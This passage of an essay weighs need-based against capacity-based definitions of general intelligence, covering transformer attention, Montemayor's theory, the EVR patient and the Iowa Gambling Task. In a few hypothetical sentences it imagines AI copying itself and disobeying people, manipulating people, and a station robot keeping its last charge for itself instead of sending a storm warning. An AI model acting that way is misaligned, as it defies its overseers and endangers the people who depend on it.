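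Some of the credit belongs to the people who designed R3CON's procedure. But the researchers also gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a folder of the CorpusQA documents and the question. Running the model Claude Sonnet 5, it chose for itself what to read and scored 70%. Coding agents do something similar when they search a large code base for the few files relevant to a bug. These systems still miss a lot. Even R3CON scored only 37% on Loong, a second test of long documents.

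Very long texts are less of an obstacle for AI models than they were. In the GraphWalks test, a model traces links through a network described in the prompt. Agentpedia, a website about AI agents, reports that with a million tokens (words or pieces of words), Claude Mythos 5 scored 97.5 out of 100 at finding the direct links to a given point, and 79.4 at a task that requires following links over several steps. However, an exact rule determines which links count, so GraphWalks tests searching more than judgement.

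Open-ended work is better evidence. Anthropic announced in June 2026 that Mythos 5, with only high-level human input, had trained a model that outperformed one recently published in *Science*, despite being 100 times smaller. Research like this requires deciding which data and methods matter, and a high-level instruction leaves most of those decisions to Mythos 5.

These results count heavily against the claim that only a being that cares can pick out relevant facts. The models probably learned to do so from text written by people who did care. Someone writing directions to a library mentions the closed road and leaves out the mimosas, and a model trained on many such texts can learn to tell relevant details from irrelevant ones without wanting to reach the library. The results don't refute everything that Dreyfus and Fodor said, because their main target was software that stored explicit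 statements and reasoned about them by rules, and language models don't work like that.

*Machines of Meaning* (2024) argues that models trained in this way have a "prediction frame problem", because they are limited to their training data and can't take in new symbols as people start to use them. That view now looks too pessimistic, since GPT-6 Astra learned to play the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3.

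### Relevance to a task and relevance to oneself

If an archivist smells smoke while looking for letters about a lawsuit, the smoke is irrelevant to her search but matters a great deal to her. The results above all concern relevance to a task that somebody set, and none is evidence that anything is relevant to the model itself. Vervaeke (2025), in *What AI Can Never Be*, accepts that language models show forms of generalized intelligence but argues that they lack embodiment and caring.

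Solving problems in general probably does not require that things be relevant to oneself. A nurse can notice that a patient's shoe is rubbing even if her own feet don't hurt. She has to know what hurts people, and her aims have to include the patient's comfort. Similarly, a model asked to shorten a report could point out that the report names a patient, if it has learned that people mind about this.

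Jaeger and colleagues could reply that whoever sets a task has already done the hardest part, by turning a messy situation into a question. This is fair for *Dracula*, but less so for the research that Mythos 5 did. Still, nobody sets questions for the crow. While it is looking for acorns, it has to notice a hawk and then stop attending to the acorns.

A machine with a standing instruction to keep a greenhouse healthy might likewise have to stop treating aphids to deal with a broken pane that nobody had mentioned. It would need a lasting aim that could interrupt its other work, but that aim could be the gardener's. Needs give animals such aims, and evolution may have had no other way to provide them, but an engineer can supply one from outside.

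The theorem prover selects only what is relevant to a set task. To prove theorems in minutes, it must be very good at choosing which earlier results to use, but it would continue the proof even if the building caught fire.

### What "attention" means in a transformer

Large language models are *transformers*, a type of neural network with a component called attention. *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (2025) describes it as a key innovation that lets the models take context into account. For each token, the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of the tokens it can draw on, which gives each of them a score, s. The weight of each token is then:

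e^s ÷ the sum of e^s over all those tokens

The network averages the tokens' values using these weights and adds the result to its description of the original token.

For the word "it" in "Because the nut was heavy, the crow dropped it," the scores might be 2 for "nut", 1 for "crow" and 0 for "heavy". If we leave out the other words, the weights are 67%, 24% and 9%, so most of what the network adds to its description of "it" comes from "nut". Nobody writes a rule for this, because training changes the network's numbers in whatever way improves its predictions of the next token, and the queries and keys change with them.

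Unlike psychological attention, a transformer's attention formula shuts nothing out completely, since the weight it gives a token can be tiny but never exactly zero. People can follow only one or two conversations at once, so attending to one means missing others. A transformer calculates separate weights for every token, many times in each layer, and has no single focus to move from one thing to another. A baby's cough can take over a parent's attention because the baby matters to the parent, whereas a transformer's weights depend only on the numbers that training produced and its input text.

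In *The Prospect of a Humanitarian Artificial Intelligence*, Montemayor (2023) counts "attention" among the terms that AI researchers have borrowed from psychology without real justification. He follows the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell in calling such labels "wishful mnemonics". In *Anthropomorphising Machines and Computerising Minds*, Floridi and Nobre (2024) think this borrowed vocabulary may be the deepest source of confusion about AI.

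The component's name is therefore no evidence that a language model can pay attention. The way the component works doesn't prove that the whole system can't, since people pay attention even though no single nerve cell does. An agent that opens three files out of several hundred has selected some information and ignored the rest. Whether that is attention in the psychological sense depends on whether the selection has to serve the agent's own needs, as Montemayor believes.

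## Montemayor's definition by attention and needs

Montemayor has given the fullest philosophical statement of a need-based definition. In his 2023 book, he counts an agent as intelligent only if it satisfies its needs because of its own abilities, and as generally intelligent if it does this for a wide variety of needs. He thinks attention connects these abilities to the needs, so a system without attention in the psychological sense has no real intelligence.

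### From needs to general intelligence

Montemayor thinks that Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, which is based on achieving goals, would count plants as intelligent. His example is tree ferns, which have thrived in difficult environments for much longer than people have. The example works better against their one-sentence definition than against their formula, which would give a fern a very low score because a fern can't change what it does to earn a new reward. But it helps to explain why he wants to add *cognitive* needs, such as a need to recognise objects, and the attention to meet them. A fern keeps itself alive, so he calls it autonomous in a minimal sense, but it seems to have neither cognitive needs nor attention.

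A shopper choosing apples can illustrate what attention does on this account. Attention starts a search when there is a reason for one. It selects the colour and shine of the apples and inhibits nearly everything else in the shop. It ends the search once she has a good apple, so she doesn't compare every one. It also fits the search into her larger plans, so that she keeps track of the time and what else she needs for dinner, mostly without being aware of it. A system can be good at a task and still fail to fit it into larger plans. Montemayor imagines a machine that fetches coffee more reliably than any person but crashes into the coffee shop.

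Success also has to come from the agent's ability. A crow that eats because an acorn lands at its feet has met a need by luck. Apart from luck, Montemayor considers mechanical automation, outside control, and the agent's own skill as explanations of a system's success. He holds that the first two are incompatible with general intelligence, which leaves skill. In animals and people, this skill works through attention. He therefore defines general intelligence as the autonomous, attentive satisfaction of many needs.

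The step that rules out automation is doubtful because much of human skill is automatic, as Montemayor agrees. He quotes the 18th-century physician Julien Offray de La Mettrie on how the body leaps back from an unexpected precipice, and he treats such reactions as part of an animal's intelligence because they serve its needs. So working automatically can't disqualify a machine. Its lack of needs must disqualify it, but the argument was supposed to show why needs matter.

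### A hierarchy of needs

Montemayor describes four basic kinds of need and adds some that only people have.

| Need | What the agent has to do | Example in the crow |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | Represent its surroundings accurately enough to act | Telling a hawk from a pigeon |
| Biological | Keep its body in working order | Eating in January |
| Emotional | Respond to feelings that guide its social life | Caring for its chicks |
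| Rational | Have consistent reasons for what it does | Inferring from an alarm call that a hawk is near, if that counts |
| Distinctively human | Live independently, find meaning, look for something beyond oneself | None |

The last row draws heavily on the work of the psychologist Abraham Maslow. His 1943 hierarchy ran from food and safety through love and esteem to self-actualization, the need to become all that one can be. He later added knowledge, beauty and, at the top, transcendence. He thought that the lower needs weaken as a person meets them, as hunger does during a meal, whereas the need for self-actualization grows stronger.

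Higher needs affect how a person treats lower ones. Someone who craves pizza every evening may refuse it because nearly everything else she wants depends on her health. The hierarchy also explains a failure that Montemayor takes from Russell's *Human Compatible*. A man wants to stand on top of Everest, and his machine flies him there by helicopter. The machine achieved the goal he stated, but he needed to climb the mountain himself.

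The list includes needs that thinking can meet, so it fits the paralysed mathematician whom nurses keep alive better than a survival-based definition does. She can't feed herself, but she can still work out what is true and give reasons for it. However, Montemayor describes autonomy as the capacity to satisfy one's needs "without the help of others". That is too strict, because it rules out both her and anyone who relies on others for food.

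The disadvantage is that some of these needs look like capacities under another name. A rational need, for example, is a need to reason consistently, which an agent meets by reasoning consistently. Montemayor first describes this as a need to give reasons to other agents, which would exclude the crow, but he later says that animals have rational needs and meet them by drawing good conclusions. On the later reading, his list overlaps with Google DeepMind's list of faculties in perception, reasoning and social cognition, but he also requires the agent to use these abilities from its own motivations.

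Counting needs would not measure intelligence either. La Mettrie proposed a law that the fewer needs an organism has, the less intelligence it has, and concluded that "beings that have no needs have no minds". Montemayor approves of the link between intelligence and the number and complexity of needs. But a child who develops diabetes acquires a need for insulin without becoming more intelligent. More needs may require more intelligence, but an agent can fail to meet its needs.

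Whether a machine could have such needs depends partly on whether it would have to be alive. The philosopher Margaret Boden pointed out that a computer can model metabolism but can't metabolise. If minds require life and life requires metabolism, no computer will ever be intelligent. Montemayor replies that life may be necessary for feeling but not for intelligence. A machine's need to keep itself in working order could serve the same function as an animal's biological needs.

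### Choosing the problem

According to Montemayor, AI researchers usually treat intelligence as solving a problem that somebody has already chosen, so a system may find the best solution to the wrong problem. He thinks intelligent beings must also be able to recognise which problems are worth their time. Children start doing this early, by working out for themselves what to pay attention to.

The theorem prover lacks this ability. Infinitely many statements follow from the axioms of arithmetic, and most are as uninteresting as the sum of two particular 50-digit numbers. The prover has no basis for choosing to prove Fermat's Last Theorem over one of those sums. Montemayor contrasts this with Descartes, who sensed that algebra and geometry had to be connected before he had shown how, so he knew where to look.

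Choosing problems may not require needs, though. A grants committee can judge which of fifty research proposals matter without needing any of the results. Montemayor cites research on algorithms that generate problems, and such an algorithm could have no needs. He could answer that the committee learns what matters from people who do need the results. That may be true, but a machine could learn it from them too.

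### Two machines with the same answer

In logic, two descriptions have the same *extension* if they apply to the same things. "Triangle with three equal sides" and "triangle with three equal angles" apply to the same triangles, but they have different meanings, or *intensions*. Montemayor uses these terms to distinguish two kinds of machine intelligence. A machine has *extensionally equivalent* intelligence if its results are at least as reliable and accurate as a person's. It has *intensionally equivalent* intelligence if it also reaches those results the way a person does, by attending to things to satisfy its own cognitive needs. In 2023 he thought that all existing AI was extensionally equivalent at best.

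Suppose the battery at a remote weather station starts running down in two days instead of ten. A technician asks a diagnostic program in her office to find the fault. The program checks the station's 40 circuits in order of how often they fail, finds a stuck heater on the ninth circuit and reports it.

A second station has the same fault, and a robot there runs on the station's battery. While cleaning a rain gauge, the robot detects that the charge is falling. It leaves the gauge, checks the circuits in the same order, finds the heater on the ninth, reports it and goes back to cleaning.

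Both machines wrote the same report a human electrician would have written, so they are extensionally equivalent on this task. The robot may be intensionally equivalent as well. It identified the falling charge as a problem, dropped another job to deal with it and stopped searching once it had the answer, all to maintain its own power supply. The program searched because the technician asked it to, and the answer mattered only to her.

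### Whether an observer could tell

Watching more than one repair might reveal the difference. If the technician goes on holiday, the program does nothing, while the robot still looks for the fault. If somebody connects the robot to mains power, the faulty heater no longer threatens it, so it has less reason to stop cleaning. But an engineer could add a rule that makes the program search whenever a station's charge falls too fast, unless the station is on mains power. With enough rules, the program might behave like the robot in every situation anyone tried. Montemayor would not count this as success. He writes that even a system that produced exactly the same results as a person or an animal would be only extensionally equivalent if it lacked needs and motivations of its own.

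An observer could also look at how the machines work. When the battery dies, the robot stops, while the program in its distant office loses nothing, so the robot has a need that the program lacks. Whether the robot has a *motivation* of its own is harder to establish. It contains a mechanism that starts a search when the charge falls, but hunger presumably depends on a mechanism in the crow's brain that does something similar. The two mechanisms have different origins, but that doesn't settle whether the robot has a motivation.

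Montemayor holds that researchers can measure how reliable an agent's motivations are and how well they fit with its other abilities and goals. Both are sensible things to measure, but they come in degrees, and an engineer could build them into a machine. By these measures, a machine could move gradually from simulating intelligence to having it.

Montemayor objects to defining intelligence by conscious experience partly because nobody can verify such experience from outside. His own definition has the same fault if he insists on a sharp difference that no measurement could detect.

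### Knowledge without feeling

Montemayor uses "conscious experience" to mean *phenomenal* consciousness, or what it is like to have an experience such as a toothache. He thinks that an agent can know things and reason without it. An experienced driver attends to the pedals, the mirrors and the other cars without being aware of most of what she is doing, and she is still responsible for how she drives. He also thinks that consciousness isn't enough for ability, since a batter can feel certain that he will hit a home run and miss the ball.

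The philosopher Paul Boghossian holds that someone who draws a conclusion must take the premises to support it, and that this rests on a conscious intuition. In quick reasoning, the intuition may have turned into a habit. Montemayor replies that people apply rules of grammar that linguists need years of training to state. A child who notices that a sentence is ungrammatical can't have learned every such rule by first having a conscious intuition about it. This reply is persuasive about grammar, but Boghossian could deny that the child is *inferring* anything when she notices the mistake.

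Montemayor thinks morality is different because it depends on empathy. He uses a psychological distinction between recognising what others feel, sharing the feeling and wanting to help. Psychopaths can be very good at recognising feelings that they don't share. A machine without feelings might have the same skill and could use it to manipulate people. He also thinks feelings depend on biology, so although a machine could become a genuine knower, it could at best simulate a moral agent. He told the interviewer Richard Marshall that he was "deeply skeptical that AIs will ever count as moral agents", although there might be a case for protecting AIs because of their value as knowers.

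One of his examples is Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery although he believes that helping him is wrong. Finn does the right thing because Jim's dignity matters more to him than the rules he has learned. The example shows that a person can be better than his moral beliefs, but it doesn't show that every moral agent must have feelings. A surgeon who no longer feels her patients' pain may still work all night to save them and refuse to operate without their consent. Psychopaths may be dangerous because they lack concern for other people, which this surgeon still has. In his glossary, Montemayor is more cautious and writes only that moral agency *may* require consciousness.

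Montemayor defines motivation as an urge or impulse to act in order to achieve a goal. This is harder to understand if an intelligent machine can lack feelings, because an urge without feeling might simply be a mechanism that an engineer can build. He also gives two answers about how general such a machine could be. In one place he says attention is enough for AGI, but in another he says a machine without emotional intelligence can't be "completely general". These claims are consistent only if AGI doesn't have to cover everything that human intelligence covers.

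Montemayor discussed intelligence without consciousness again, along with the idea of a *collective* artificial intelligence, in the AITEC Podcast episode *Carlos Montemayor*, recorded after the book came out. The book suggests that AI may turn out to be more like a bank or a government agency than a person. A bank has no feelings, but it has to stay solvent, so it looks out for bad loans and ignores most other news. The bank as a whole might meet Montemayor's definition if its solvency counts as a need, but it doesn't if only the staff have needs.

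### A servant with needs of its own

Montemayor objects to Russell's plan for *beneficial* machines, which serve people's objectives. He argues that a truly generally intelligent machine has its own needs and decides how to meet them, so it can't be wholly subservient. A machine that is wholly subservient is, in his view, a tool, however useful. He concludes that genuinely intelligent AI can't be beneficial in Russell's sense, whichever method engineers use to build it. Such a machine wouldn't have to be brilliant to be dangerous. He describes machines about as intelligent as gorillas that copy themselves and start to disobey people.

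The conclusion does not follow from a lack of subservience alone. Teachers and neighbours have their own needs and still do other people a lot of good. Montemayor seems to allow for this, because he argues that the best way to align intelligent machines with people is through attention that satisfies similar needs. Similar needs might help a machine understand what people care about, but they can also cause conflict, as when two hungry crows find one acorn.

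Russell doesn't ask for complete obedience either. In a passage that Montemayor quotes, Russell expects that machines may insist on people keeping control of their own lives, and that "machines will say no" to some requests. Similarly, a doctor who refuses to prescribe antibiotics for a cold uses her own judgement, but her aim is still the patient's health. To keep the dilemma, Montemayor would have to show that an aim to benefit somebody else can't be an agent's own, and parents are good evidence that it can.

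The dilemma does point to a real drawback of giving machines needs. The robot at the weather station might save its last hour of charge for itself instead of sending a storm warning. An engineer who cared most about the warning would have a reason to choose the program.

### How much the word assumes

The dilemma depends on the assumption that intelligence includes autonomy. Montemayor writes that genuine AI would "by definition be autonomous". He defines attention as selecting what is relevant to an agent's own needs, and autonomy as relying on one's own capacities to satisfy one's goals and needs. By these definitions, a machine without needs is not attentive, autonomous or intelligent, whatever it can do. Such a working definition is not an argument against someone who calls the same machine intelligent and means that it reasons well.

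Montemayor justifies this use of the word by arguing that neither the enormous benefits nor the existential risks people expect from AI make sense without some autonomy. But a program that proved any theorem on request would be an enormous benefit, and Bostrom's sand-counting machine could be catastrophic even if a programmer had typed in its goal. Montemayor concedes that merely extensionally equivalent systems could also bring considerable advances and risks.

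Montemayor also appeals to trust. People rely on a fridge for one job, but they trust a teacher on many subjects because she can tell what is important. This is a good reason for a definition of general intelligence to require judgement as well as reliability. It isn't obviously a reason to require needs, which can make someone less trustworthy. For example, a friend who is desperate for money may not give reliable advice about whether her car is worth buying.

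Autonomy here must be a capacity that an agent can have without being able to use it, since a prisoner whose guards decide when he eats, works and sleeps is as intelligent as he was before his arrest.

Montemayor doesn't always use "intelligence" in the narrower sense. He describes extensionally equivalent systems as simulations that lack the underlying capacities for intelligence. But when he contrasts intelligence with emotion, he writes that "the simulation of intelligence (defined as problem-solving) is still intelligence". The weather station's program is intelligent in this second sense.

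### Bridges, borders and baking

Montemayor supports his account with mistakes that machines made in or before 2019, several of them from a book by Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis. When Marcus and Davis asked Google when the first bridge was built, the top result described an iron bridge from 1779, built thousands of years after the first. The question-answering site WolframAlpha gave the distance from San Diego to the Mexican border as 1,144 miles, because it measured to the centre of Mexico. An AI that Janelle Shane trained on a television baking contest produced a jumble of bread, hair and eyes without faces. Montemayor argues that an agent with a real need to represent its surroundings would never make mistakes of this last kind.

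These examples are now out of date, and he concedes that Google's search engine wasn't an AI. Finding Dracula's victims, which a system built on a language model managed, is far harder than telling the first bridge from the first iron bridge. The way machines improved also counts against his explanation. Engineers used more data, larger networks and better training, and didn't have to give the systems needs, so a lack of needs probably doesn't explain the shortcomings of the machines of 2019.

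Even if machines still made such mistakes, that would be weak evidence that the machines weren't intelligent. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* distinguishes "familiar" from "strange" intelligence and rejects the idea that AI advances in a line from narrow skills to human level and then beyond. It builds on the philosopher Susan Schneider's description of "savant" systems, which are superhuman at some things and far below people at others. If AI develops like this, a mistake that no animal would make is evidence of an unfamiliar mixture of strengths and weaknesses.

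Montemayor thinks that talking to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, risked being a farce even when its answers were what a person should have said. His reason is that people who talk to each other usually share some purposes and can hold each other responsible for what they say, while GPT-3 had no purposes to share. This matters in some conversations. A woman who has just learned that she is seriously ill may want to talk to someone who can be sorry. But if she asks whether two medicines are safe to take together, she most needs a correct answer.

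### A prover with curiosity

The crow is intelligent by Montemayor's definition. It has many needs, and it meets them by attending to acorns, hawks and chicks as each becomes important. It would not meet his standard for AGI, which must be comparable to human intelligence in scope and complexity. Living in an aviary would make little difference to whether the crow counts as intelligent. A keeper would meet some of its biological needs, but the crow would still have to recognise and keep track of objects by its own abilities.

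A crow that hatched with all its abilities would presumably also count as generally intelligent, as long as it could shift its attention from one need to another. But Montemayor puts so much weight on curiosity and on learning how to learn that he might call it less intelligent than a crow that had learned the same things.

The theorem prover is not intelligent, and on Montemayor's account it doesn't even make inferences. An argument is a relation between statements, whereas an inference is something an agent does and is responsible for.

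But if engineers made the prover curious, it might choose its own conjectures, drop the dull ones and keep working without prompts. Montemayor counts finding good problems to be curious about among the most fundamental needs of intelligent agents, so the prover might satisfy a need of its own whenever it found such a problem. Yet it would lose nothing else if it stopped. If interest in a problem is enough to create a need, engineers can give a machine needs by programming its interests. Otherwise, a mathematician who proves theorems out of curiosity isn't satisfying a need either.

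## Evidence from people and animals

Whether we define general intelligence by cognitive capacities or by the satisfaction of needs, we would judge most people the same way, since those who reason and remember well can usually also hold down a job and keep their friends. Our judgments would differ for someone who kept their cognitive capacities but could no longer run their life. Neurologists have described such people, many of whom had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region in the lower middle part of the frontal lobes.

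### An accountant with an IQ over 130

Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described the best-known case in 1985, under the initials EVR. He was an accountant and a leader in his community, happily married with two children. When he was 35, an operation for a brain tumour damaged this region on both sides.

His IQ was still over 130, according to Newstead, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *The Paradox of the Frontal Lobe Paradox*. He got a perfect score on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which is much like the card test that GPT-5 failed. Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1994), in *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex*, add that his working memory was intact and that he handled social problems and ethical dilemmas about as well as healthy people, as long as someone described them to him in words.

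Outside the laboratory he did badly. Schneider and Koenigs (2017), in *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, report that he lost work because he was unreliable and disorganised, went bankrupt in an ill-advised business and eventually had to move in with his parents. Wu, White and colleagues (2018), in *Executive function in high-functioning autism*, report that he also divorced twice in two years and could take two hours or more to choose a restaurant.

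EVR was about as intelligent after the operation as before by most capacity-based definitions, but much less intelligent by a need-based one, though he could presumably still feed himself and cross a road. Ordinary usage doesn't settle which kind of definition is right, since his friends might have called him both brilliant and an idiot about money.

The evidence for such cases is more limited than their fame suggests. Newstead and colleagues searched for work on patients who do well on tests but poorly in daily life, and found 28 relevant texts among 20,537 results. Six of the seven case studies dated from before 2000, and some recent articles cited one another's opinions as evidence. But the review doesn't include the group studies of this brain region. Schneider and Koenigs describe a larger group of patients who reliably showed poor decisions, blunted emotion and little insight into their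 own condition.

The tests may also have missed a capacity that the patients had lost. Some researchers think that older IQ tests measured too little fluid reasoning, though *A Meta-Analysis of Relationships between Measures of Wisconsin Card Sorting and Intelligence* also cites a study that found no link between frontal damage and scores on a test of reasoning with patterns. Research on several disorders, summarised in *The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in multiple sclerosis*, suggests that the missed capacity is something other than g. A loss of g largely explains patients' poor results on card sorting and similar tests, but not their trouble with multitasking or understanding other people. In one multitasking test, patients run a list of errands in a shopping centre, and those with ventromedial damage do poorly.

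Someone who defines general intelligence by capacities can therefore say that EVR had lost one, the ability to organise a task that nobody has laid out for him. This ability fits under executive functions and social cognition, which are already on Google DeepMind's list. The reply is fair, but it can't be repeated indefinitely. If the list grows each time someone with full marks manages his life badly, then capacities are being chosen by whether people need them to succeed in life, and the definition has become partly need-based.

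### Four decks of cards

Bechara and colleagues wanted a laboratory test that EVR would fail. In their test, which later researchers call the Iowa Gambling Task, a player gets $2,000 in play money and turns over 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Every card pays something, and some also carry a penalty. The player doesn't know the schedule of wins and penalties or when the game will end.

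| Deck | Payment per card | Penalties in ten cards | Total of those penalties | Result after ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | 5 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | 1 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | 5 | $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | 1 | $250 | +$250 |

A player who took cards only from A and B would lose the whole $2,000 after 80 cards, while one who took cards only from C and D would finish the game $2,500 ahead.

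The 44 healthy players tried all four decks, favoured A and B for a while because they paid more, and then moved to C and D. EVR and six patients with similar damage started in the same way but kept going back to A and B. Nine patients with damage elsewhere in the brain, several of whom had poor memories, played like the healthy group. Bechara and colleagues retested EVR over the next six months, and he did not improve, whereas healthy players did better with practice.

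The patients noticed their losses. Like healthy players, they avoided a deck for a few turns after a large penalty, but then they returned to it. In a version with immediate penalties and delayed rewards, the penalties influenced them more. Bechara and colleagues concluded that these patients are insensitive to future consequences, whether good or bad.

### Feelings as a filter

Damasio's explanation is the *somatic marker hypothesis* ("somatic" means bodily). Suppose a woman once lost her savings to a charming business partner and felt sick about it. *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex* (Damasio, 1996) proposes that her ventromedial cortex stores a link between that kind of situation and the bodily state. When another charming partner turns up, the link reactivates the state, either in her body or only in her brain's map of the body. The feeling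 marks the offer as bad, and she may turn it down before going through the figures. The state can also influence her without her noticing it.

Without such markers, Damasio writes, options and outcomes "become virtually equalized", and a person has to reason through all of them. That would account for the two hours spent on a restaurant. It is also a proposal about the frame problem, since EVR resembles Dennett's robots, which had sound logic and no quick way to discard what didn't matter. The markers come from the processes that regulate the body, so if Damasio is right, human beings reason well about their lives partly by using equipment that evolved to keep them alive. (His later work on a neural network with needs grew out of the same interest in homeostasis.)

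The main evidence came from measuring sweat through the skin's electrical conductance. Healthy players' conductance began to rise slightly just before they reached for a bad deck. According to *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task*, patients with ventromedial damage reacted to wins and losses as they happened but didn't develop the reaction before choosing.

Tiago Maia and James McClelland (2004) doubted that healthy players relied on hunches. Earlier researchers had asked players general questions about the game. Maia and McClelland asked players to rate each deck and estimate what it paid, and found that those who chose well could nearly always report enough to justify their choices. This removes one reason to believe in unconscious markers, but it does not refute the hypothesis, because Damasio allows markers to be conscious and a feeling could still help to produce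 the knowledge.

Barnaby Dunn, Tim Dalgleish and Andrew Lawrence (2006) reviewed the evidence more broadly. The bad decks also involve larger sums, so the reaction may reflect the size of the stakes. When another group ran an experiment in which the good decks had the larger swings, players sweated more before choosing those. People with spinal injuries that cut off much of the feedback from their bodies played normally. Damasio can say that their brains simulated the feedback, but then it is hard to name a result that would count against his theory.

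The order of the cards matters too. According to the schedule printed in *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?*, deck B has no penalty until the ninth card, so a player can be $800 ahead before the first loss. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah (2005) rearranged the decks so that the heavy losses came early, and patients with ventromedial damage then played as well as healthy people. The patients seem to have trouble giving up a choice that used to be good, which would also fit a man who stays in a failing business.

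Later work supports the link with this brain region better than it supports the theory about the body. Schneider and Koenigs cite recent studies that replicated the original result, and a study of 344 patients in which failure at the task was most strongly associated with ventromedial damage. Damage to the outer side of the frontal lobes can also lower scores, probably for other reasons. Patients with ventromedial damage have trouble keeping track of how much they value things. They may prefer X to Y and Y to Z, but then choose Z over X. In a 2017 experiment, they kept choosing a food after eating their fill of it.

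That last result is the most relevant to needs. In Keramati and Gutkin's formula, food loses its value as hunger falls, but in these patients the value of food apparently did not change with hunger. Their reasoning was still largely intact. Logic and vocabulary can therefore survive when the system that ties choices to needs is faulty, which counts against the claim that such capacities depend on that system from moment to moment.

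Intellectual abilities might still depend on valuing things normally during childhood, since EVR had 35 normal years before his brain damage. In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues described two adults whose prefrontal damage dated from before they were 16 months old. Both had normal general intellectual ability, but unlike EVR they also reasoned poorly about moral and social problems presented verbally. Two cases are limited evidence, but they suggest that valuing things normally helps a child learn about people and matters less for learning arithmetic. These cases can't show that a machine needs the same upbringing, because a language model can learn about people from their writing and an infant can't.

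### Test scores and the course of a life

EVR is an exception. People who do well on intelligence tests also tend to do well at school and work, and to live longer. In Tarmo Strenze's 2007 meta-analysis of long-term studies, earlier test scores had a correlation of about 0.56 with later education and about 0.2 with income. If we treat both outcomes as bell curves, a person with an IQ of 115, higher than about 84% of people, would on average have more education than 71% of people and a higher income than 58%.

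Bettina Roth and colleagues (2015) found a correlation of 0.54 between intelligence test scores and school marks, after correcting for measurement error. Researchers long put the correlation with job performance at 0.51, but Paul Sackett and colleagues (2022) argued that earlier researchers had overcorrected, and they lowered the estimate to 0.31.

The evidence about health is the most relevant to needs. Catherine Calvin and colleagues (2011) combined 16 studies of more than a million people whose intelligence had been tested in childhood or early adulthood. People who scored 15 IQ points higher had a 24% lower risk of dying during the follow-up period. Adjusting for parents' social class hardly changed this association, but adjusting for education roughly halved it.

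These figures support the view that cognitive capacities help people meet their needs. It is harder to say how much of the benefit comes from the capacities themselves. Schools and employers select people by tests similar to IQ tests, which would produce some of the correlation even if the abilities were useless afterwards. Education also raises intelligence. A meta-analysis by Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob (2018) found a gain of one to five IQ points for each extra year. A correlation of 0.2 with income means that other things, such as luck, health, parents and how much a person cares about money, account for 96% of the variation.

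The figures also don't transfer to machines. A high score predicts a long life in people because those who can solve the puzzles can usually also read a medicine label and remember the dose, and they usually want to get better. A program with the same score may be able to read the label and remember the dose without having a life to prolong.

The psychologist Robert Sternberg thinks intelligence tests don't measure much of what people need to get what they want from life. He and his colleagues tested 85 children in a Kenyan village on their knowledge of herbal medicines that villagers used against parasites. Children who knew more about the herbs, and so were better able to treat themselves, tended to score lower on vocabulary tests. Sternberg's explanation is that families who expected a child to stay in the village taught the child about herbs, while families with other plans put schooling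 first.

Since 2019 Sternberg has argued for what he calls *adaptive intelligence*, which includes helping to keep the world fit to live in. He points out that average IQ rose by about 30 points during the 20th century while people went on heating the climate. The Kenyan study is a better argument than this one, because people can damage the climate, however intelligent they are, when each of them gains by it. Similarly, a traffic jam can form even if every driver made a sensible decision to take the car.

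Knowledge of herbs is also a capacity, so a list for Kenyan villages could include it. But the choice of knowledge to list would then depend on where people live and what they need there. Hendrycks and colleagues chose American school examinations, which suit their standard of a well-educated adult but would suit most other places less well.

### A general factor in mice and monkeys

Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik (2017) reviewed the evidence that other animals have a general factor too. In one study, Louis Matzel and colleagues gave 56 mice five learning tasks, including finding a platform hidden under water and telling smells apart. A mouse that learned one task quickly tended to learn the others quickly, and a single factor accounted for 38% of the variation. Simon Reader and colleagues compared 62 primate species by how often scientists had reported them using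 tools, inventing new behaviour, deceiving one another and so on. One factor accounted for 65% of the variation between species.

Fairly weak correlations are enough to produce the 38%. Five unrelated tasks would give 20%, and rather more by chance in a small sample. An average correlation of only 0.225 would give 38%, by the same calculation that gave 55% for ten human tests with correlations of 0.5. Marc-Antoine Poirier and colleagues (2020) collected 555 correlations from studies of many kinds of animal and found an average of 0.185, which they considered weak support for general intelligence.

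The primate figure has a different problem, because it compares species. Some species may be ahead of others at everything, as with children of different ages. It doesn't follow that the chimpanzee that is best with tools is also best at deceiving other chimpanzees.

Even a strong factor might not be a general ability to think. Researchers often reward animals with food, and a hungrier animal may try harder at every task. If so, the factor would partly measure a need. Matzel's group guarded against this by using tasks with different incentives. Franck Ramus, commenting on the review by Burkart and colleagues, objected that they treated general intelligence as a single thing that evolution must have selected. He thinks it can emerge from many separate abilities, each useful in its own way. Godfrey Thomson held a similar view about people.

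Burkart and colleagues themselves wanted further tests before anyone equated the factor with general intelligence. They also pointed out that when an animal performs a skill so quickly and confidently that it looks built in, the skill may have developed automatically, or the animal may have learned it and practised until it became automatic. Watching an adult crow hide food doesn't show which happened, so it can't settle whether the imaginary crow meets the definitions based on learning.

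### Birds that remember where they put things

Some animals meet a need very well with a narrow skill. Clark's nutcracker, a relative of the crow, hides tens of thousands of pine seeds in autumn and finds many of them months later, often under snow. In laboratory tests of four related species that store food, nutcrackers were particularly good at remembering places but had no such advantage in remembering colours. So whatever makes their memory for places so good doesn't improve their memory in general.

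Such a skill can affect whether a bird survives. Benjamin Sonnenberg and colleagues (2019) put up groups of eight feeders for wild mountain chickadees, small birds that also store food. Each bird wore a tag that opened only one feeder. Young birds that made fewer mistakes finding their feeder were more likely to survive their first winter. This is some of the most direct evidence that a cognitive capacity helps animals meet their needs in the wild, though the capacity is a specialised one.

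Other evidence suggests that broader ability also helps. Benjamin Ashton and colleagues (2018) gave 56 wild Australian magpies four different puzzles and found that birds that did well on one did well on the others. Females with higher scores also raised more young. This may be because they were cleverer, though good health could have improved both their scores and their breeding success.

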